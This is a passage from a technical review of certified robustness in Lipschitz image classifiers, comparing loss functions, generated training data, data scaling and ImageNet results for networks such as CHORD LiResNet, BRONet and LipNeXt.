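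To measure how much the moving target lowers certified accuracy, Hu and colleagues trained two networks with each loss, a plain convolutional network with twelve layers and a LiResNet with twelve blocks, both 256 channels wide. The GloRo loss here is the TRADES variant, which balances clean accuracy against robustness. Certified accuracy is measured at a radius of 36/255.

| Test images | Network | GloRo clean | EMMA clean | GloRo certified | EMMA certified |
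|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 71.7 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 53.4 | 50.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain | 42.2 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 30.3 for the last figure.)

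EMMA raises certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is within sampling error, and by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the other two datasets. This pattern fits the explanation based on the changing rival class. But EMMA also lowers clean accuracy on those two datasets by 2.2 to 3.6 points. With EMMA, the LiResNet on CIFAR-100 certifies 70% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 65% with GloRo, so part of the gain may come from a stricter demand for robustness. A GloRo loss with a larger training radius might have produced a similar shift, but Hu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

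The training radius can differ from the test radius. Hu and colleagues started at a tenth of 36/255, raised the radius steadily to 72/255 by the middle of training and kept it there. They also tried a version of EMMA that always uses the full radius, much like the 2018 loss. This version constrained the network more strongly, so they had to use a smaller radius or weaker data augmentation (random changes to the training images) to avoid underfitting. Those adjustments could lead to overfitting, and the overall results were worse, though they give no figures.

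### Limited capacity and logit annealing

Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every training image a large margin, so the loss should stop spending effort on images that already have one. Their proof uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin m. With probability 1 − δ, its average over n training images is at least

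P_e − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

P_e is the probability of misclassifying a new image. R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the available functions can match random signs on the training images. Lai and colleagues bound R by L/m times the average length of an image. A small L therefore keeps R small, which prevents the training loss from falling far below P_e, so some training images must have margins below m.

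At realistic sizes, this bound on R is too loose to prove anything. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7. With L = 1 and m = 1, the bound allows R to be as large as 27.7. The theorem's lower bound on the average ramp loss is then roughly −55, which is uninformative because a ramp loss is never negative.

The distance between images of different classes does limit their margins. If two such images are a distance d apart, the difference between the scores for their two classes can change by at most √2 L d from one image to the other. If the network classifies both correctly, this difference must change by at least the sum of their margins, so that sum cannot exceed √2 L d. This limit is compatible with the 99.96% accuracy on random labels, because a network can classify two close images correctly with tiny margins.

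Lai and colleagues also plotted their networks' margins and found that no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the weight γ of certificate regularization. On CIFAR-100 test images, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied most under certificate regularization, with a variance of 0.100 compared with 0.080 for logit annealing.

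They had three objections to certificate regularization. Its gradient jumps when an image becomes correctly classified, it can dominate training on images that are already classified with high confidence, and it tends to sacrifice clean accuracy. The objection about dominance depends partly on how one measures the gradient. It grows without limit relative to the probability p_y, but relative to the margin it is always γ. Even a constant pull is too much for an image with a large margin, since cross-entropy's pull would have faded by then. The third objection finds little support in the tests below, which use a narrow ten-layer LipConvNet with BRO layers on CIFAR-100:

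| Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| With certificate regularization | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |

Certificate regularization improves all three certified accuracies with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and logit annealing raises them by a further 0.7 to 0.9 points. In wider networks and with SOC or LOT layers, logit annealing's advantage over certificate regularization at 36/255 ranged from 0 to 1.1 points.

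The results for larger networks are less uniform. The next table shows the change in these networks, in percentage points, when Lai and colleagues added logit annealing to EMMA, which CHORD LiResNet had already used.

| Network | Test images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 37 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
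| CHORD LiResNet, generated images | CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, 75 million parameters | Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| BRONet, 86 million parameters | ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, every figure improves. Lai and colleagues see this as support for their capacity argument, since limited capacity should matter more on a harder dataset. On CIFAR-10, the smaller BRONet gains at the smallest radius and loses at the two larger ones, while CHORD LiResNet with generated images does the opposite. The same loss with the same settings can therefore raise certified accuracy at either the smallest radius or the larger ones, depending on the network and the training images.

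The improvement may not come from the annealing factor itself. If A leads both rivals in the three-class example by the same margin, annealing raises the pull on A from 0.88 to 1.15 at a margin of 1, but lowers it from 0.67 to 0.33 at a margin of 2 and from 0.35 to 0.01 at a margin of 3. However, the networks never reached a margin of 3 on a training image. With more than three classes, p_y is usually lower, so annealing has less effect at a given margin.

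Varying β points the same way. Lai and colleagues trained a ten-layer LipConvNet on CIFAR-100 with four values:

| β | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6 | 35.5 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 7 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 24.3 | 16.1 |

As annealing gets stronger, certified accuracy hardly changes at 36/255 and falls steadily at 108/255. No experiment used β = 0, which would leave only the AOL loss, so much of the gain over cross-entropy could come from the offset and temperature that Prach and Lampert had already introduced. The offset also differs between experiments, because an oversight in the code set it to 2√2 instead of 2 for the LipConvNets.

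### Exchanging clean accuracy for larger radii

AOL Large and CPL XL illustrate how much a comparison on CIFAR-10 depends on the radius:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |

CPL leads AOL by 6.9 points in clean accuracy, the two are practically tied at 36/255, and AOL leads by 16.0 points at 108/255. The networks differ in their layers as well as their losses, so this table cannot show whether the loss caused the change in lead.

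A loss can produce such a crossing without any change in the network. In a toy example, twenty images lie along a line, and a single score f is positive for one class and negative for the other. Ten positive images are at position 0, nine negative ones are at −2, and one unusual negative image is at 0.2. The score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so an image's certified radius is |f|. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, offset − margin), where the margin is f for positive images and −f for negative ones, and f is as steep as allowed.

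With an offset of 0.15, the total loss is lowest when f is 0.15 at position 0. The unusual image is then classified correctly, but f is only −0.05 there, so the prediction is barely robust. Raising the offset to 1 moves the lowest loss to f = 1 at position 0. This misclassifies the unusual image, where f is now 0.8, but gives all the others a radius of 1.

| Offset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
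|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 95 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Both rows allow the same set of functions and differ only in the offset. Changing the offset lowers clean accuracy, leaves certified accuracy unchanged at a radius of 36/255, and greatly increases it at larger radii. CPL and AOL show the same pattern.

Temperature works in a similar way. For small τ, or large T, Béthune and colleagues expand the cross-entropy of a two-class network as

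log 2 − τ y f(x) / 2 + terms of order τ²

where y is +1 or −1. Only the average of y f(x) then matters, which is the average certified radius with misclassified images counted as negative. Maximising this average can sacrifice many images for the sake of others, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be barely better than chance even when the classes do not overlap. In a test with two clusters per class, holding 90% and 10% of the data, a low τ made the network ignore the small clusters as if they were noise. A high τ made it fit them.

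They also tested this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network of 0.4 million parameters. They kept the architecture fixed and varied τ in cross-entropy, the margin in the hinge loss, and the settings of a third loss that combines the hinge loss with the average margin. Tuning a loss moved the network along a frontier between clean and robust accuracy. Araujo and colleagues saw the same kind of trade-off when they varied only the offset for SLL.

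These experiments make it likely that much of the difference between AOL and CPL comes from this kind of trade-off. They do not show how much, because none of these papers reports training both networks with the same range of offsets and temperatures.

A new loss is a real improvement if it raises one accuracy without lowering another. The evidence that logit annealing does this is good on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, where it raised all four accuracies, but weak on CIFAR-10. EMMA's gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder to judge, because they came with lower clean accuracy and Hu and colleagues report only one radius. Even the clear improvements come from comparing one setting of each loss, and a better temperature for the older loss might recover some of the difference.

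The best τ also depends on the amount of training data. Béthune and colleagues trained a network on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A higher τ allowed a closer fit, but the network needed more images to bring its test accuracy close to its training accuracy. With a low τ, the two accuracies were close even on small training sets, but accuracy soon stopped rising.

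## Longer training and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers have tried training for more epochs and adding images generated by a diffusion model trained on the dataset. The gains from more epochs soon shrink. Generated images raised the certified accuracy of three recent networks at radius 36/255 by 6.0 to 8.3 points, about as much as the switch from ReLU to MaxMin did in 2021.

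### Passes through the training images

The main networks differ up to fivefold in training length:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| SOC-20 | 27 | 200 |
| CPL XL | 236 | 200 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 | 1,000 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 | about 800 |
| BRONet | 68 | 800 |

(The figure for CHORD LiResNet is the point where its published training curves end. LipNeXt follows the same training recipe.)

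The number of passes is a poor guide to the amount of computation. CPL XL takes 163 seconds per pass, so its 200 passes take about 9 hours. CHORD LiResNet takes 32 seconds per pass on A100 graphics processors, so 800 passes take about 7 hours. The hardware may account for part of this difference.

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), Prach, Brau and colleagues fixed the training time instead of the number of passes over the data. They built the same plain convolutional network with each of seven kinds of layer, in four sizes from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and trained each network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on a single A100. All networks used MaxMin and AOL's loss, with an offset that corresponds to a training radius of 72/255. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and scored them on a held-out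 tenth of the training images rather than on the test images.

A fixed time limit puts slow layers and large networks at a disadvantage because they complete fewer training passes. A pass with SOC took about three times as long as one with ordinary convolutions, and Cayley, LOT and BCOP were slower still. The table below shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 after 24 hours. The last column repeats the earlier results from the CIFAR-10 table.

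| Layer | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.3 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| CPL | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| LOT | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 | out of memory | 64.3 |
| SLL | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 64.8 |
| AOL | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| BCOP | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
| Cayley | 59.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 61.4 |

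SOC moves from fifth place in the earlier results to first, while SLL falls from first to fourth. SLL's earlier lead probably came more from its size and its 1,000 passes than from the layer. SOC also came first on CIFAR-100, but LOT did best on Tiny-ImageNet, and CPL did best on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

The medium networks usually did better than the large ones, which is consistent with large networks completing fewer passes in a day. LOT is the most extreme case, losing 5.9 points from small to medium. The most likely cause is too few passes, although training may also have become unstable. Speed does not explain the ranking of the layers, however, since SOC and LOT are slow but rank near the top. Prach and colleagues instead attribute the ranking to shortcuts, which CPL, SLL and SOC contain, and to starting training as the identity, which AOL and LOT do.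 BCOP and Cayley have neither feature and come last.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested the effect of computation more directly. They trained three models for increasing numbers of passes over the same 50,000 images. Clean and certified accuracy both rose, but each doubling of the training time added less than the one before. Most of their reported results come from runs of 3,000 passes, 15 times the standard recipe for SOC networks. Even so, their CPL network certified only 62% of the test images at 36/255, so training longer on the same images has limited benefit.

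### How the generated images enter training

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. After training, it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) had already reported large gains in adversarial training from such images.

For CHORD LiResNet, Hu and colleagues first trained a diffusion model called EDM on only the CIFAR-10 training images. EDM replaced IDDPM, the older model used to generate images for LiResNet. FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. EDM scored 1.79 and IDDPM scored 3.27.

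The generator produces images of a requested class, and that class becomes each image's label. Some of these images do not look like their class, so Hu and colleagues ran them through an ordinary classifier with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and discarded the 20% whose labels it gave the lowest probabilities. In the final version, each training batch of 1,024 images had 256 real images and 768 generated ones.

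Outside data enters this process only through the filter. Its classifier had learned from 940 million other images before Hu and colleagues retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10. It does not choose the labels, but it does decide which images stay. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on certified accuracy at 36/255, always with the CHORD LiResNet network:

| Generator | Filter | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
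|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 : 0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | no | 1 : 1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | no | 1 : 1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | yes | 0 : 1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Most of the 8.9-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from using generated images at all. Mixing real images with an equal share of unfiltered images from the older generator added 6.4 points. The better generator then added 0.5 points, the filter added 0.4, and a higher share of generated images added 1.6. The filter's gain on CIFAR-10 is within sampling error, so outside data hardly matters there. On CIFAR-100 the filter added 1.1 or 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which makes the generator produce images of the wrong class more often.

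The most surprising result is in the last row, where a network trained only on generated images certified 75.4% of the real test images, 6.2 points more than the same network trained only on real images. The generator's only CIFAR-10 training data was the same 50,000 real training images.

Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify, not because they are better images. On their account, a Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to memorise hard images, such as outliers and images near the boundary between two classes. Adding easy generated images makes the hard ones a smaller part of the training set, which leaves more capacity for the rest. As evidence, they note that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. They also cite a result by Azizi and colleagues in which ordinary classifiers lost accuracy when generated images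 outnumbered real ones six to one. Ordinary networks can fit hard images fairly easily, and most of those images help them generalise.

The table does not show whether this account is right, because adding generated images changes both the number of different images and their average difficulty. Removing the hardest real images without adding any new ones would separate the two effects.

### The gain within each network

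The next table compares three networks with and without generated images. The CHORD LiResNet results come from Lai and colleagues, who report both cases at all three radii. The two middle columns give certified accuracy at 36/255, and the last three give the percentage-point gains in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at the two larger radii.

| Network | Real only | With generated | Clean | 72/255 | 108/255 |
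|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.8 | 78.1 | +6.0 | +9.8 | +10.2 |
| BRONet | 70.6 | 78.3 | +5.6 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 73.2 | 79.2 | +3.2 | +9.2 | +11.6 |

At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rises by 8.3, 7.7 and 6.0 points for the three networks, and all three gain more at larger radii. Generated images also raise clean accuracy, whereas changing the loss often improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

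The comparison is nearly controlled. Each row uses the same architecture and number of parameters in both cases, and BRONet and LipNeXt also keep their loss functions unchanged. LipNeXt used the generated images from the CHORD LiResNet project, while Lai and colleagues used public collections with 4 million images for CIFAR-10. The cleanest evidence is still CHORD LiResNet's increase from 69.2% to 78.1%, because only the training images changed.

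Adding generated images also increases the amount of computation. If a pass still covers all 50,000 real images, using three generated images for each real one adds 150,000 images, so the network processes four times as many images per pass. This extra computation may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain much of it, because Prach and Lampert found that extra computation on a fixed training set has a much smaller effect than extra data.

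Generated images also bring the designs closer together. At 36/255, the three networks are up to 3.4 points apart when trained on real images alone, but 1.1 points apart when trained with generated images. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet falls from 2.6 points to 0.9, which is less than two standard errors if one treats the two tests as independent. A design that does better on a small training set may therefore have little advantage on a larger one. However, the LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters stands out, with 81.7%.

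The benefit of generated images depends on the network. The original LiResNet gained 3.2 points from IDDPM's images, while CHORD LiResNet gained 6.4 points from the same generator's unfiltered images. The added dense layers probably explain much of the difference, since they increased the network's capacity to learn from more images.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, found that they could predict the size of this benefit from the gap between a network's training and test accuracy before adding generated images. Networks with larger gaps gained more. This fits the two LiResNets, because a network that cannot fit 50,000 images has little use for more. With generated images, Altstidl and colleagues beat the previous best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 by 3.95 points. Because this is a lead over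 other people's networks, it may differ from what the images added to any one network.

### From underfitting to overfitting

A network underfits when it does badly even on its training images, and it overfits when it does well on them but much worse on new ones. For years, researchers considered underfitting the main problem of Lipschitz networks. Prach and Lampert wrote in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seemed a bigger challenge than generalising. The CHORD LiResNet developers agreed and added dense layers to address underfitting.

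A year later, Prach and Lampert showed that Lipschitz networks of moderate size can fit CIFAR-10 after all. They trained a convolutional network with CPL layers and a plain network of eight dense AOL layers for 3,000 passes over the training images, without the usual random crops, flips and erased patches. They set the loss offset to √2, which corresponds to a training radius of 1. The dense network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius.

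The overfitting does not depend on this unusual setup. With the random changes on, a CPL network still certified 93% of the training images at 36/255 but only 62% of the test images. An ordinary convolutional network reached 94% on the same test images, so the CPL network's clean accuracy does not explain the gap.

A Lipschitz network can therefore underfit after a short training run with strong random changes to the images, even if it is large enough to fit them. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10. They limit this conclusion to the present number of images and say that a much larger training set would need larger networks.

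When trained only on real images, the larger LipNeXt network has lower certified accuracy at 108/255 than the smaller one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, but the larger network might instead have traded certified accuracy at large radii for clean accuracy, as it would with a smaller loss offset. With generated images, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii, by 2.5, 0.6 and 0.9 points. The drop at large radii therefore disappeared with more data, which supports the overfitting explanation. On CIFAR-100, however, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius without generated images. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 (50,000) but ten times as many classes, which makes it harder to fit, so a larger network may still have had room to improve.

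### Certified accuracy and the number of images

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of training set size by training on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so every network processed the same total number of images. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points.

A constant gain per doubling means that certified accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of images n. Starting from 62% at 50,000 images, the rule is

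certified accuracy ≈ 62 + 5 · log₂(n / 50,000)

The formula predicts 67% with 100,000 real images, 72% with 200,000 and 77% with 400,000. Going from 62% to 90% would take 5.6 doublings, to about 2.4 million images. The formula reaches 100% at about 10 million images, so the real curve must flatten before then. Prach and Lampert saw it flatten on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high. On CIFAR-100 they saw the opposite end of the curve, which is almost flat when there are too few images to do much better than guessing. The full curve is S-shaped, and CIFAR-10 lies on its straight middle part.

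Dense and convolutional networks reached similar certified accuracy when trained for long enough. In ordinary image recognition, convolutional networks do far better because they assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Under a Lipschitz constraint, this assumption seems to reduce the number of training images needed only slightly.

By the same rule, the 8.9 points that CHORD LiResNet gained from generated images correspond to 1.8 doublings, or about 120,000 additional real photographs. The developers had far more generated images than that. Prach and Lampert give the number as 1 million, whereas Lai and colleagues describe the public collections they used, partly from the same project, as containing 4 million. If each generated image had helped as much as a real one, 1 million of them would have added 22 points, and 4 million would have pushed certified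 accuracy above 100%.

Prach and Lampert also ran this test on their own networks, using up to 1 million generated images and 3,000 passes at every dataset size. With network size fixed, certified accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 images, but the gains eventually faded. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain this. CHORD LiResNet's higher result shows that a better design can extend the improvement. The fading gains therefore have at least two possible causes, lower-quality images and small networks, which the experiments do not separate.

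### Nearest neighbours as an explanation

Prach and Lampert say that they do not know why the relation is logarithmic, but they offer two ideas based on nearest neighbours. In the first, a network's success on a test image depends only on the few training images that resemble it most. Suppose it depends on just one, the nearest. If the training images arrive in random order, the chance that the n-th is the nearest so far is 1/n. The expected number of times that a new nearest image appears while the set grows from n₁ to n₂ is then

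1/(n₁ + 1) + 1/(n₁ + 2) + … + 1/n₂ ≈ ln(n₂ / n₁)

Growing the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 images gives ln 2, or about 0.69, improvements per test image. Growing it from 1 million to 2 million gives the same number but takes 20 times as many new images. If each improvement is worth about the same, every doubling helps by about the same amount.

The second idea concerns the distance to the nearest training image, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d*) if the images fill a space of d* dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, but neighbouring pixels are so closely related that the images occupy far fewer dimensions. Prach and Lampert estimate d* at about 28 from the measured distances. Each doubling of the training set then multiplies the distance by 2^(−1/28), or 0.976. This is a reduction of only about 2.4%, so several doublings in a row shrink the distance by nearly equal amounts.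 If certified accuracy rises steadily as the distance falls, it must also rise steadily with the logarithm of n.

The measured distances on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Prach and Lampert also found that 1-Lipschitz networks do better on average on test images with a close training image, at least when they measured closeness by angle. This correlation doesn't show that closeness itself helps, since typical images may both have close neighbours and be easy to classify.

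The same figures imply that progress by this route alone would be slow. Halving the distance from a test image to the nearest training image takes about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many training images. Prach and Lampert calculate that at least 10³¹ training images would be needed for a typical test image to have one within a distance of about 1. By the same scaling, the distance with today's 50,000 images is about 9.

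A distance of 1 matters because an image's certified radius can shrink by at most the distance the image moves. If a training image has a certified radius of 1.14, every image within a distance of 1 has the same predicted class and a certified radius of at least 0.14, or 36/255. At a distance of 9, the training image's certificate guarantees nothing. Current networks still certify most test images at 36/255, so they must be using regularities that hold across many training images. The nearest-neighbour argument does not describe how they learn these regularities.

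## ImageNet and models with billions of parameters

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and each image has 49 times as many values at the usual resolution. In *Scaling in Depth*, the first version of the LiResNet paper, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) reported a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1, which was, to their knowledge, the first ImageNet result with a deterministic guarantee.

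### What kept deterministic methods off ImageNet

Hu and colleagues saw no theoretical barrier to training older designs on ImageNet, but in practice Cayley, BCOP and SOC layers did not easily fit into memory with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Computing Local-Lip's bounds separately for each image also took too much time and memory.

A convolution in the Fourier domain needs one matrix per pixel, so its memory use grows quickly with image resolution. With 64 channels at full resolution, a single layer has 50,176 matrices of 64 by 64 complex numbers, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes, not counting memory for gradients.

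LiResNet avoids most of this overhead in its first layer, which cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into one vector. The remaining layers work on a 16 by 16 grid, the same size as in the CIFAR-10 version. The first ImageNet network had 588 channels, the same as the number of colour values in a patch, so this step need not discard any information. The later layers are ordinary convolutions with estimated norms, which need much less memory than orthogonal ones.

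The number of classes is a separate difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on random subsets of 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, once with ordinary training and once for robustness at radius 1. From 100 to 1,000 classes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by about 10%, while the robust network's clean and certified accuracy both fell by about 30%. They suggest that a robust network must keep a gap of twice the radius between any two regions with different labels, and that this is harder with more boundaries.

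ImageNet's labels also make certification harder, because many photographs show several objects but have only one label, and some labels are wrong. A network that certifies "dog" for a picture of a dog with a ball has to learn to ignore the ball, even though "ball" is the correct label for other pictures. Hu and colleagues propose certifying that the correct class stays among the top few predictions, which would avoid this conflict.

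Underfitting was the remaining obstacle. In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. But before LiResNet's linear shortcut, adding layers to a Lipschitz network soon stopped helping or made training fail.

### Results at 36/255 and at radius 1

The next table gives the published results on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues re-ran CHORD LiResNet, and the other rows come from each network's developers.

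| Year | Network | Training images | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | real | 51 or 86 | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| 2023 | CHORD LiResNet | real + generated | 83 or 98 | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| 2025 | CHORD LiResNet, re-run | real | 98 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| 2025 | CHORD LiResNet, re-run | real + generated | 98 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 18.9 |
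| 2025 | BRONet | real | 86 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| 2025 | BRONet | real + generated | 86 | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | real | 1,000 | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | real | 2,000 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

(The papers disagree about the size of the two older networks. The lower figures are from the LipNeXt paper.)

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 6.2 points in three years, and clean accuracy rose by 11.4 points. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead over earlier work at this radius, but their table also includes a BRONet result with generated images that is only 0.5 points below LipNeXt's. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but used no generated images.

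An accuracy near 41% on 50,000 validation images has a standard error of 0.22 points, so a lead of 0.5 points is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, assuming the two tests are independent. Among networks trained only on real images, LipNeXt leads by 3.6 points, far more than sampling error would explain.

LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet with generated images is much clearer in clean accuracy, at 4.7 points. As a result, LipNeXt certifies a smaller share of the images it classifies correctly, 72% compared with BRONet's 78%. This may be partly because LipNeXt was trained at up to 1.5 times the test radius and LiResNet at up to twice, and a smaller training radius usually favours clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet results at 72/255 or 108/255, where BRONet might be ahead.

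At radius 1, the published series has only two designs:

| Network | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, first version | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The LipNeXt paper lists LiResNet's clean accuracy here as 18.8%, but *Scaling in Depth* reports that figure as the accuracy under attack. The 8.2-point gain in certified accuracy is large, but the baseline was weak. LiResNet's developers obtained its result before they made the EMMA loss adapt to each image, which they later found improves results. Nobody has published a radius-1 result for CHORD LiResNet or BRONet, so it is unknown how much of the gain those models would have achieved.

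Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Radius 1 on ImageNet is about as strict per pixel as 36/255 on CIFAR-10, so LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is most comparable to its 22.4% on ImageNet, not 41.2%.

### What generated images and BRONet's changes added

CHORD LiResNet improved on LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.3 points, but it both changed the architecture and added 2 million generated images. In the re-run by Lai and colleagues, the newer architecture reached 35.3% without generated images, only 0.3 points more than LiResNet, and 38.4% with 2 million of them. Nearly all of the improvement on ImageNet therefore came from the images, whereas on CIFAR-10 the architecture alone had added more than 2 points. The re-run's 38.4% almost exactly matches the 38.3%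 originally reported, although its images came from a different generator and its clean accuracy was 1.9 points higher.

On ImageNet, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points at radius 36/255, 2.4 at 72/255 and 2.0 at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, the gains were more than twice as large and grew with the radius. The ImageNet gains were likely smaller because the dataset already has over a million real photographs. Adding two million generated images roughly triples its training set, while adding the public collection of 4 million to CIFAR-10 gives about 80 times as many different images.

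Lai and colleagues also measured how much each part of BRONet added to CHORD LiResNet on real images:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| plus logit annealing | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| plus L2 pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| plus BRO convolutions | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

More than half of the 2.3-point gain in certified accuracy at radius 36/255 came from the loss function. L2 pooling, which replaced a learned layer for shrinking the feature map, mainly raised clean accuracy. LipNeXt also uses L2 pooling.

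### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

Earlier orthogonal layers store an unconstrained matrix and compute an orthogonal matrix from it at every training step. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues store the orthogonal matrix itself, with updates that keep it orthogonal. Mathematicians had long used this approach, called manifold optimization, but Hu and colleagues know of no earlier use in certification.

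An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights, which generally makes them stop being orthogonal. Suppose the current weight matrix X is the 2 by 2 identity and the step adds the matrix A with rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). The sum stretches every vector by a factor of 1.005, and a hundred such factors multiply to 1.64. LipNeXt instead multiplies X by a rotation. If G is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate, the basic update is

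X ← X · exp(A), with A = −(η/4) · (XᵀG − GᵀX)

As in SOC, A is skew-symmetric and exp(A) is orthogonal, so the updated X is orthogonal too. In the example, exp(A) is a rotation by 5.7° and stretches nothing. LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. (The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the step that makes A skew-symmetric, so a re-implementation should follow the equations.)

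Computing a matrix exponential exactly at every step would be too slow for large matrices. But large networks train with small learning rates, which keep A small, so a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … are enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms from the size of A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

| Size of A | Last term kept |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | A²/2 |
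| 0.05 to 0.25 | A³/6 |
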